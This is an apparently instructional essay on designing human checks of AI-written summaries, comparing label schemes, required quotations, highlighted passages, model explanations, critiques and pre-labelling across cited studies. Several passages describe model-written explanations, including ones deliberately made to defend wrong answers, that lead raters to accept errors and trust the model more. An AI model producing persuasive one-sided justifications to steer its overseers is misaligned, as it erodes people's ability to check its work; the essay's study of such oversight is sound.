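Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from errors like this. They took accurate summaries of books and television episodes, had GPT-4o-mini divide each one into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a new story. In one original summary, Mike becomes violent, and then Amy breaks up with him and goes out with John. In the reordered version, she goes out with John first, which makes her seem partly to blame. People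 who inspected a sample of the altered summaries found that nearly all had changed in meaning, although the events themselves stayed the same.

Zheng and colleagues then tested automatic checkers by how often they scored an accurate summary above a reordered one. Guessing would give 50%. A method that had GPT-4o-mini verify one fact at a time was right 50.5% of the time, while the same model reading the whole text was right 64.2% of the time. Methods that worked sentence by sentence ranged from 52% to 57%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better with the whole text. But neither a model nor a person can detect a wrong order from separate facts that are all true.

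This test included no human raters, so we don't know how often people miss reordered events. A rater is more likely to notice them when each claim is highlighted within the summary than when the claims are in a list. Raters also need a way to record the problem. Koh and colleagues gave their raters a separate error type for sentences that a model had linked incorrectly.

When a summary is split into claims, causes are easier to preserve than the order of events. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep the cause of an event in the claim about it, so their readers could catch errors such as a man becoming a murder suspect "due to the meticulous nature of the murders", when he was actually suspected because he had abused the victim. About 11% of the unfaithful claims they analysed got cause and effect wrong.

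A claim-by-claim check misses omissions because there is no claim to judge. Krishna and colleagues' definition of faithfulness doesn't count omissions as errors. But if the summary reports Mara's accusation and leaves out that she later withdraws it, readers will get the story wrong. *SoK* makes the general point that a sound claim can still mislead, since people infer more from it than it states. Splitting a text into claims may therefore lose what the text implies, even if every statement is preserved.

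Sometimes the meaning of a single sentence depends on the whole source. In one of the stories that Subbiah and colleagues used, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and reports, "Her heart was mine". According to the summary, he dreams of finding love. By the end, it is clear that he lured her in to kill her and eat her heart. The raters who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed this error, though it is obvious once someone points it out.

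### Adding a whole-summary pass

The natural remedy is to have raters read the summary once more from start to finish after they have judged the claims. They know the source best at this point, so the extra reading costs little. The five minutes that Krishna and colleagues allowed for a whole-summary rating would add about an eighth to a 40-minute check. The rater looks for problems that were not on the list:

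- events in the wrong order, or a cause that the source doesn't give
- a missing fact that changes how a reader would understand the rest
- a minor part of the source that takes up much of the summary
- any sentence that reads differently now that the rater knows the whole story

Kim and colleagues' study is the best sign that reviewing the whole summary finds problems that judging separate claims misses. After judging the claims, readers commented on each summary as a whole. They had marked 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus as faithful, yet they complained about omissions in 52% of its summaries and about the order of events in 33%. At least a fifth of its summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. However, the readers commented on the list of claims, not the summary's original text, so GPT-4 may have caused some of the ordering problems when it wrote the list.

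Subbiah and colleagues also judged whole summaries when they found the 19 extra unfaithful ones, but their skill or discussions could explain the result as well as the format does. They missed 11 that the sentence raters had caught, so a whole-summary check can't replace checking individual claims.

No study has added a short pass like this to a claim-level check and measured how many more errors the same raters find, but it takes so little time that it is worth including anyway. Raters should describe each problem and quote the sentences involved, so that a second person can check it in the same way as a flagged claim. Asking for another score out of 100 would bring back the disagreement that splitting was meant to reduce.

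## Wording the question when the verdict is a matter of judgement

Two raters can find the same passage, read it carefully and still give different verdicts on a claim. One of them may be wrong, but the instructions may also leave the case open. Suppose a summary of Mara's story also contains these three claims:

- "Dorn is afraid of Hale." The story never mentions fear, but Dorn stops talking whenever Hale comes in, and he asks Mara not to repeat what he has told her.
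- "Mara finds the logbook entry and shows it to Dorn that night." In the story, she waits until the next morning to show him.
- "The beacon's radio signals travel at the speed of light." This is true, but the story never mentions their speed.

Careful raters could part over each of them:

| Claim | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dorn's fear | Supported if the rater accepts the inference, otherwise not supported | Supported or inconclusive |
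| The logbook | Not supported if every detail counts, supported if only the main event does | Contradicted or supported |
| Radio signals | Not supported by the story, supported if general knowledge counts | Inconclusive or supported |

With a third label, raters still disagree on all three claims, but an analyst can see that one rater found that the logbook claim conflicted with the story, while nobody found a conflict in the other two.

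### Definitions for three labels

Raters need rules to decide such cases in the same way. In the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues defined their labels for a sentence as follows:

- **Supported:** at least one source supports every part of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any part. Raters may rely on an inference only if it is transparent and logically valid.
- **Inconclusive:** no source refutes the sentence, but at least one part lacks support, for example because the inference is speculative or the evidence conflicts.
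- **Contradictory:** a reliable source refutes at least one part, and no equally strong evidence supports that part.

A fourth label, "none", covers opinions, rhetoric and anything else that raters can't verify. Raters label a sentence by its worst part, so they label the whole sentence "contradictory" if even one detail is contradicted.

This rule settles the logbook claim, which is contradictory because of "that night", but raters can still disagree about whether the claim about Dorn is a valid or speculative inference, because Dorn might be keeping a secret from Hale without fearing him. The claim about radio signals needs a change to the definitions. Huang and colleagues' experts checked sentences against the scientific literature, which supports the radio claim. A faithfulness check has to use the story as its only source, which makes the claim inconclusive.

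### What more labels cost and what they show

A rater using two labels can stop at the first unsupported part of a sentence, but one using three labels and the worst-part rule has to check the remaining parts too, because the story might contradict one of them.

They also have to judge another boundary, which can be unclear. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers and language models marked errors in short texts such as weather forecasts and football reports. When the crowdworkers labelled an error "not checkable", the models chose the same label only about a quarter of the time and chose "contradictory" about 40% of the time.

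In return, the analyst learns what kinds of mistakes a summarizer makes. Ding and colleagues found that 15% of model-written sentences were unfaithful, and that most of these (12% of all sentences) added something to the source without contradicting it. The analyst can merge two labels later if the distinction proves unreliable, but can't recover a distinction that raters never recorded.

Ding and colleagues also divided supported sentences into two groups. In 61% of all sentences, every event, relation or state had an equivalent in the source. In another 13%, the source supported the sentence only by implication. This group and the 9% that needed outside knowledge make up about a fifth of all sentences, more than the share of unfaithful ones. The rule for judging inferences and outside knowledge could therefore change a summarizer's score more than all of its clear errors do.

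Extra labels help only if their definitions are precise. Ding and colleagues criticize two vague labels in an earlier collection, FaithBench. "Benign" covers invented content that a reader finds acceptable, and "questionable" covers cases where the answer may depend on whom you ask. In one FaithBench summary, a golfer ties a record by scoring two holes-in-one. The record in the source was for five holes-in-one by all players that day. Of the four people who judged the sentence, one chose "benign" and two chose "questionable", although the sentence is wrong.

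### Inferences that look like inventions

Experts also disagree about what counts as an inference. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners checked notes of 57 mock consultations against the recordings. For each consultation, they corrected five notes and listed the incorrect statements and omissions. One of the five notes was by the doctor who held the consultation, but the raters didn't know this. They found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements in the doctors' notes and 3.9 in the models'.

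A lead clinician then rechecked two of the doctors' notes and agreed that the first contained two errors. In the second, three of the five raters had marked errors, but the lead clinician found none. For example, two raters had rejected the statement that the patient didn't check their blood sugar at home. The patient had never said so, but had said that their diabetes was generally well controlled. Doctors conventionally record whether a patient needs home monitoring as a sign of severity, so the lead clinician thought the doctor had inferred this.

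The lead clinician's verdicts are debatable. The second note also states that the patient couldn't remember their last check-up for blood pressure or diabetes, but in the recording the patient mentioned a blood test three weeks earlier. In the first note, the lead clinician counted the word "bilious" as an error because the patient never used it, but acknowledged that doctors conventionally describe vomit that way when there are no warning signs. The lead clinician therefore treated a conventional inference as an error in the first note but accepted one in the second.

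Two notes are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show a gap in the instructions. The raters' page of worked examples covered wrong numbers, repetition, grammar and style, but not inferences.

### A question with two meanings

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), three professional proofreaders checked three summaries of each of 100 news articles for factual errors. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.52, 0.25 and 0.13. Shaib and colleagues had expected much higher agreement. They suggest that the raters may have differed in their tolerance for minor errors such as vague wording, or that the low agreement may reflect the cognitive load of judging factuality, but they did not test either explanation.

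Another of their results makes load less convincing as the main cause. The raters also checked for grammar and formatting problems before they saw the article, so they had no source to search. Agreement was no better overall, with kappas of 0.05, 0.54 and −0.08. Different standards among the raters could explain the low agreement on both questions.

The question's wording may also have contributed. On the form, raters had to say whether any summary contained factual errors and then, "specifically", whether any contained phrases that did not appear in the article. A good paraphrase contains many such phrases, so raters could disagree about whether to flag it, depending on whether they took the second part literally. For Mara's story, a clearer question would be "Does the story state or strongly imply this claim?"

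### Rating several qualities

Developers often want scores for coverage (whether a summary includes the important points) and coherence as well as faithfulness. If a rater gives all the scores together, one score may influence another, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a rater who likes a summary's clear prose may judge its faithfulness too generously.

There is little direct evidence of how strong this halo effect is. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared human scores for different qualities across several kinds of generated text, but no summaries. Most correlations were below 0.5, although scores for how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was had a correlation of 0.76, so raters don't usually give one overall impression under several names. But correlations can't measure a halo effect, because a text that is good in one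 way may really be good in another. A better test would be to make a summary's prose clumsier without changing its claims and see whether its faithfulness scores fell.

Some researchers separate the ratings as a precaution. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition between systems that turn structured data into text. The organizers had crowdworkers rate quality and naturalness in separate tasks, and showed them the data only when they rated quality, to keep the correlation between the two ratings low. They followed *RankME* (2018), which found that ratings became more consistent when people compared texts on a continuous scale.

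A long list of qualities can also overload raters. Moramarco and colleagues cite a study in which three experts had to score clinical summaries on 30 criteria and found the task too difficult and detailed.

Separate passes need not take much longer. A rater can judge the coherence of Mara's 230-word summary in a minute or two without reading the story, so a different person could do this. Judging faithfulness and coverage requires the story, which a second person would need another 22 minutes to read. Having one rater judge all the claims first and then the coverage saves that time.

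### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Raters can also highlight the words that are wrong and name the type of error, as in a study by Kasner and colleagues, which lets a second person check each mark. But the marks in that study were not very reliable, even though the researchers had used a test to pick the best 50 of 230 crowdworkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two workers' marks averaged 0.21, or 0.13 if the error types also had to match. When the researchers checked 108 of the marks, they judged only 45.3% of them correct.

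This doesn't show that numeric scales are better, because nobody rated the same texts on one. A scale can hide the same disagreement, because two raters who each notice a different error may both give a summary four out of five.

Highlighting is also a weak method for long summaries because an unmarked sentence may be one that the rater checked and accepted or one that they never read. It is safer to require a verdict on every claim and have raters highlight the wrong words only in claims they reject. Kasner and colleagues also point out that highlighting doesn't suit omissions or overall style.

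### Requiring a quotation

The best evidence on asking raters to justify their verdicts comes from relevance judging. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, had crowdworkers judge 700 web pages. In one version of the task, workers gave only a verdict. In another, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. Five workers judged each page in each version:

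| | Verdict only | Verdict and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with two categories (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with three categories (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy of one worker (two categories) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined (two categories) | 86% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from requiring workers to provide them. Workers may have read more carefully, or careless ones may have avoided the version that required more effort for the same pay.

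Every measure improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. If the majority verdict of five workers is right for 86% of pages but each worker is right only 65% of the time, two workers can agree on at most about 69% of pages. Kappa could then be no higher than 0.37, well below the reported 0.61.

Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without, but they made only about half of the judgements. McDonnell and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which providing justifications doubled the time trusted annotators needed. For the 20 claims about Mara's story, the extra time would be 40 seconds if each claim took 2 seconds longer, or about 14 minutes if the time per claim doubled from 41.4 seconds.

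An unsupported claim has no supporting passage to quote. McDonnell and colleagues let workers type a fixed phrase when the page had no suitable text, which happened in about 10% of cases. In a check of summaries, a fixed phrase would make rejecting a claim easier than accepting it, which might encourage false alarms. Requiring a written reason only for rejections would have the opposite effect and encourage missed errors. Raters could instead quote the closest passage they found, whether they accept or reject the claim. For claim 14, that passage is the logbook scene.

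Quotations also help separate mistakes from disagreement. Suppose one rater accepts the claim about Dorn's fear and another rejects it. If both quote the scene where he falls silent, they disagree about the inference. If the one who rejected it quotes a different scene, that rater may have missed the evidence. McDonnell and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 92% to 96% when they kept only the verdicts whose quotations overlapped most.

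### Decision rules and doubt

Ding and colleagues broke the verdict down into a series of questions, such as whether a sentence contains a fact and whether the source supports it. The form rejected any final label that conflicted with these answers. For Mara's story, the questions could be:

1. Could the story confirm or refute this claim? If not, leave it out of the score.
2. Does the claim have two reasonable readings? If so, answer the remaining questions for each.
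3. Does the story contradict any part of it? If so, mark it "contradicted".
4. Does the story state every part, or imply it so strongly that no other explanation fits? If so, mark it "supported".
5. Would general knowledge fill the gap? If so, mark it "needs outside knowledge", and otherwise "inconclusive".

Under these rules, the claim about Dorn's fear is inconclusive, because he may have another reason for his silence. A developer who wants to allow ordinary inferences could change the fourth question to ask what most readers would conclude.

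Worked examples should cover borderline cases like this one, since raters need little help with obvious ones. Ding and colleagues trained their raters on standard examples, then quizzed them on difficult cases. They also wrote rules for recurring problems. For instance, a summary could repeat a named person's statement as fact, but had to show uncertainty if the source was anonymous.

Detailed instructions don't suit every group of raters. McDonnell and colleagues' crowdworkers disliked reading examples for each category, and the definitions left them unsure where some pages belonged. Each new batch also included cases the instructions didn't cover, so the researchers switched to short instructions and plain category names. Short instructions make sense for a half-minute task, but someone who spends 40 minutes on a summary has more reason to learn detailed rules.

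McDonnell and colleagues left out a neutral option because it would give workers an easy way to avoid deciding, but a forced choice hides doubt. Huang and colleagues asked experts for a verdict and, separately, whether they were certain, confident or uncertain. Low confidence can help to decide which claims to recheck, but high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, as the experts' results on the hidden tests showed.

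"Unsure" should also be a separate option from "inconclusive", which describes the evidence rather than the rater's state of mind. Otherwise, a rater who runs out of time may choose "inconclusive", and the analyst will count an unfinished search as a fault in the summary. A box for "I did not finish searching" would prevent this.

### Settling split verdicts

When raters disagree, a third person can compare their verdicts and quotations. McDonnell and colleagues tested a related method, in which reviewers saw the first worker's verdict and quotation and could change the verdict. They report that reviewers corrected 82% of the errors and added none. These figures seem to be for four reviewers combined, because they imply a final accuracy of 96%, whereas a single reviewer raised accuracy only to 85%.

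Reviewers who see an earlier verdict may defer to it, as second raters did in Huang and colleagues' pilot. Raters should therefore first judge claims independently, and the adjudicator should not know who gave which verdict.

Huang and colleagues used a blind comparison like this on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from paper abstracts. Their automatic checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, SciFact's own evidence did not justify its label. One claim labelled "true" was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants, but about twice the odds of cancer for a rare mutation, with a wide margin of error. For the other 17 cases, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which came from the checker. They sided with SciFact in six cases and the checker in four, and could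 not settle the other seven.

An adjudicator should likewise be able to leave a claim unresolved. If the instructions don't settle the verdict, it is best to write a new rule, recheck similar claims, and keep the original verdicts so that others can see where raters disagreed. This procedure catches an error only when raters disagree about the claim.

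## Giving raters passages, explanations and model verdicts

Software can help before any adjudication, while a rater is still checking, by pointing to passages in the source, explaining why a claim is right or wrong, or proposing a verdict. All of these save work, but they also take over some of the judgement that the developer is paying the rater for. For claim 14, the rater might get:

| Kind of help | What the rater sees | What is left for the rater to do |
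|---|---|---|
| Full text with search | The whole story and a search box | Find the evidence and judge it |
| Passages | The logbook scene and two conversations between Dorn and Mara | Judge these passages, and decide whether to look for others |
| Explanation | A paragraph arguing that Dorn must have told her, since they discuss the beacon | Notice the gap in the argument |
| Verdict | "Supported", with buttons to confirm or overturn it | Decide whether to check at all |

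The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output or advice when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters might always defer to a model that has "spoon-fed" them a persuasive explanation, which would leave little point in having a person check.

### Highlighted passages

Highlighting leaves nearly all of the judgement to the rater. To test it, Krishna and colleagues first compared eight programs that match a claim to sentences in the source. They used 125 claims from summaries of science fiction stories and had marked the best evidence for each claim by hand. The most accurate program, SuperPAL, ranked the right sentence in its top three for 61% of the claims and in its top five for 68%.

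They then had raters check 100 claims, half of them with planted errors. Raters saw no highlights, up to five sentences chosen by SuperPAL, or sentences that the researchers had chosen by hand:

| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Median time per claim | Median time for the first five claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
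| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Even the hand-made highlights did not make raters more accurate. But the planted errors were crude, which left little room for improvement, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would help with an error as subtle as the one in claim 14.

Highlights did speed up the first five claims. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to a learning effect. At first raters don't know the story, so highlights save them from searching it. After a few claims, they remember roughly where things happened and need the highlights less. But the median time over all claims was longer with automatic highlights, perhaps because raters read the highlighted sentences and then searched anyway.

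By the same rough calculation, checking the 20 claims about Mara's story takes 20 minutes without highlights, 19 with automatic highlights and 15 with hand-made ones. Someone has to search the story to make highlights by hand, so they save time overall only if several raters share them. Automatic highlights may be more useful when raters check only a few claims from each source, because these raters have little chance to learn the source. However, they would also be the least able to notice a misleading highlight.

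### Why highlights fail on unsupported claims

A matching program looks for sentences that resemble the claim, and it can usually find some even if nothing in the source supports the claim. For claim 14, it would probably pick the logbook scene and a conversation between Dorn and Mara. The rater couldn't tell from either passage whether Dorn says the crucial thing elsewhere.

The rater can't treat missing support as a sign of an error either. If the top five sentences include the supporting one for 68% of true claims, they leave it out for about six of the 19 true claims about Mara's story. To the rater, those six look just like claim 14, with several highlights that are on the right subject but don't settle whether the claim is true. A rater who rejected all seven would catch the error but also wrongly reject six true claims.

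The raters described much the same problem. Four of the five whom Krishna and colleagues questioned found highlights useful only sometimes. The highlights helped most when a summary copied the source almost word for word. One rater wrote that they were "often a mess" in summaries with many errors. Others complained that the highlighted sentences left out a character's name, or confused similar things from different parts of the source. Three of the five said they could not have judged the claims from the highlights alone.

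So highlights mostly help raters confirm true claims, which already take the least work to check. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to read the whole source and not rely on highlights alone.

### Full article, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of help in one experiment. They recruited 162 people online to check facts that a model had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had instructed the model to write these wrong answers so that they were plausible.

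One group could open the full article as a PDF and search it. The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer. The third saw a paragraph in which a model explained its view of the answer. The last two groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
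| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If people accept a share a of the right answers and catch a share w of the wrong ones, then

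accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting one from the other gives w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6. For the full article, w is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or 74%. These figures are approximate because the researchers excluded some responses and the share of wrong answers may not have been exactly 30% in each group.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who read explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers, far more than either of the other groups. Their overall accuracy was similar because they also accepted almost every right answer. Accuracy would be even more misleading for a typical summary, where errors are rarer. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, accuracy would be 90% with the full article, 84% with passages and 95% with explanations,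 so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose explanations.

People also did not notice that the explanations were misleading them. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. Those who read explanations trusted them no more than the others trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the model that wrote the answers much more (5.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups).

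This was a hard test for explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. When an answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why it was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model with neutral instructions would probably mislead people less often. The experiment still shows how easily people can accept a one-sided argument instead of checking the answer.

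Passages look like the best compromise, since people using them caught at least as many errors as people with the full article and took about a quarter less time. But people using passages also raised more false alarms, and the advantage may not hold for complicated claims. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated short facts, such as a location, from answers that listed or summarized several things. The kind of help made no difference to accuracy on the short facts. On the longer answers, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations or passages, but only the difference from explanations was statistically significant.

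Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected a complicated answer when the three paragraphs did not contain all of it. Schmidtová and colleagues suspected something similar of workers who could not find a fact in a long hotel description. Many claims in a story summary draw on several scenes, so raters who get passages should also get the full source, with each passage linked to its place in the text.

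### Searching for yourself

It may also matter who does the searching. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had 560 people rate the accuracy of nine answers by language models to general questions. Three of the answers were true, three were subtly false and three were badly false. One group saw no search results, another saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran the search themselves. Their average ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), were:

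| Search results | True answers | Subtly false answers | Badly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results and results people searched for themselves both made people more sceptical of false answers, by similar amounts. Only those who searched for themselves also gave true answers higher ratings, and they were the most confident in their ratings. The results contained a correct answer about 91% of the time in both groups, so the results themselves don't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI system seems to be confirming its own answer. A simpler explanation is that people who searched had to upload a screenshot of their results, while those with fixed results could ignore them.

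Search results were of limited help, since people who had them still rated subtly false answers at about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale. They were also judging general knowledge, such as a popular belief about health, which one good web page can confirm or refute. A rater checking claim 14 can search only the story, which never states that Dorn kept quiet.

### How much of a model's check to show

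A model that checks a claim produces search results, evidence, reasoning and a verdict, and a developer can show raters any of these. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine versions of this help at Google DeepMind, along with a group that got none. Raters used the web to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the checking model's confidence was lowest. The model was right on 60.5% of them, while raters without help averaged 69.3%.

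Only the version that gave raters the search results and a list of selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. When the model's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the model got right. On those it got wrong, raters did significantly worse than they would have alone, leaving no net gain. In another version, raters saw two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This prevented over-reliance but did not help raters, who may have ignored both arguments.

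The gain from showing evidence alone is modest, and because nine versions were compared against the same group, a p-value of 0.023 for one of them is not strong evidence. But the pattern agrees with the CSIRO experiment, in which people could still catch errors when shown passages but not when shown explanations. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on people who use AI for practical tasks and similarly concluded that source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they made checking easier, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

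Warnings are a poor substitute for hiding the verdict. Raters in the DeepMind study saw several notices that the model's material could mislead them but still relied on it too much. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising. For a summarizer, such a description might tell raters that it often misattributes statements or actions.

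Help that works for new raters may stop working later. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, the accuracy of people working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. On the difficult sentences, selected evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, were now less accurate than those who had no help. A developer who tests an aid in the first week should therefore test it again once raters have had some practice.

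### Lists of possible errors

Raters can also be shown critiques, which are short model-written notes describing possible flaws in the summary. Two older studies from OpenAI tested critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is especially relevant because it used summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and people had to list as many flaws as they could find. Some of them also saw up to eight critiques by a model, which they could copy with a click.

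In one set of summaries, the writers had hidden a flaw. People found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. They took about as long either way, apart from the time needed to record more flaws.

People with help also reported more flaws that weren't there. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, about the same as the 73% for those made without it. But people with help made many more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Across the whole study, most of the extra criticisms were minor, and many were about missing information. The increase in factual errors found was smaller.

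McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of them than other contractors did. The reviewers were experienced programmers who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When they started from CriticGPT's critique, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone and invented fewer problems than the model did alone.

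The contractors often deleted the model's comments or left them unchanged, but they seldom added their own. People therefore seem better at filtering a list of suspected errors than at adding to it, and a bug missing from the list may well go unnoticed. Raters checking summaries could easily miss unlisted errors in the same way.

None of these studies compared critiques directly with explanations that defend a claim, but the two seem to cause opposite errors. People who read a defence accepted more wrong answers, while people who read criticisms found more real flaws but also reported more that didn't exist. If missed errors matter more than false alarms, a list of suspected errors is the safer choice, as long as raters have to quote the source before rejecting a claim.

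### Confirming or overturning a model's verdict

Pre-labelling goes further by having a model propose a label for every item, so that people only correct the labels they think are wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants saw a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, and scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

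Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the suggested one. They made fewer corrections than the others, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics.

A small amount of extra typing was therefore enough to make people accept more suggestions. Ding and colleagues required their raters to give evidence and reasoning for every sentence they marked as unfaithful. Their raters were two committed researchers who may not have minded the extra work, but a rater paid per item might mark sentences as faithful to avoid it. This is another reason to ask for a quotation with both verdicts.

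People caught some kinds of wrong value far more often than others. They rejected 82% of values with a typing mistake, such as confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to see the problem, they rejected only 31%. Raters given pre-labels in a summary check would probably also catch a wrong name far more often than a wrong inference.

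People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but raised more false alarms. More than half of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If only one in 20 had been wrong, the extra false alarms could easily have cancelled their advantage. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect.

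Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them. *ReFEree* (2026) describes such a comparison for summaries of computer code. Three people edited labels proposed by models, and the edited labels had a correlation of 0.94 with labels people had produced from scratch. This is reassuring for ranking summaries. But a uniform shift doesn't affect a correlation, so it would stay high even if people who saw the suggestions missed slightly more errors in every summary.

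### Reviewing verdicts that a model disputes

Raters can instead judge the claims on their own first, then look at the model's verdicts only where they differ from theirs. In Huang and colleagues' study, the specialists first checked claims from research reports unaided, and then a model checked the same claims. Where the model disagreed with the recorded label, a specialist compared its evidence with the existing reasoning and changed the label only if the model's case was stronger. The researchers repeated this with two stronger systems.

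The experts' accuracy on the hidden test items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%. In the first of these reviews, the 143 items divided as follows:

| Expert's first verdict | Model's verdict | Expert's verdict after review | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
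| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts accepted the model's correction on 32 of the 40 items where they had been wrong and the model was right, which corrected 22.4% of the verdicts. They switched to the model's answer on only four of the 23 items where they had been right and the model was wrong, which made 2.8% of the verdicts wrong. The model alone was right on only about 73% of the items, so the experts and the model together did better than either did separately.

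That is much less over-reliance than in the CSIRO experiment. These were specialists in their own fields, and they already had a verdict and reasons before they saw the model's. Deciding first may well have helped. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

It is much harder to tell how much of the rise to 90.9% came from the models. The experts saw the same claims again in every round, and no group rechecked them without the models' help. The three reviews took about half as much expert time as the first pass, and some people would have found errors in that time anyway. Most of the hidden items were false, so an expert who became more willing to reject claims would have scored higher without judging any better. Rejecting more claims can't explain the final score by itself, because 130 correct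 verdicts require accepting at least ten of the 23 true claims. A fair test would give one group the model's evidence and another group the same extra time without it.

The method can also miss mistakes that the expert and the model share. The first review corrected none of the 16 items that both got wrong, and these made up more than half of the 28 mistakes that remained. A later model can expose some of them, which is probably one reason why accuracy kept rising.

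Reviewing disputes is a good use of expert time. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 in the first pass to 361, 247 and 182 in the reviews. When Huang and colleagues simulated experts reviewing only a random three quarters of the disputes, final accuracy was still 89.5%. Ding and colleagues used a similar check for summaries. Their two raters looked again at every label that at least one of several models disagreed with.

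For Mara's story, a rater would judge all 20 claims without the model's help and then see its evidence for the perhaps two or three on which they disagreed. A rater who had accepted claim 14 would recheck it only if the model had flagged that Dorn never mentions the beacon's switch.

### Replacing the rater

If a model checks claims better than people do, a developer may wonder why people should check them at all. Huang and colleagues' automatic checker was 87.2% accurate on their test claims when it ran on GPT-5, and 83.4% accurate with the older GPT-4.1. The other checkers they tested with GPT-4.1 were 52.5% to 69.1% accurate.

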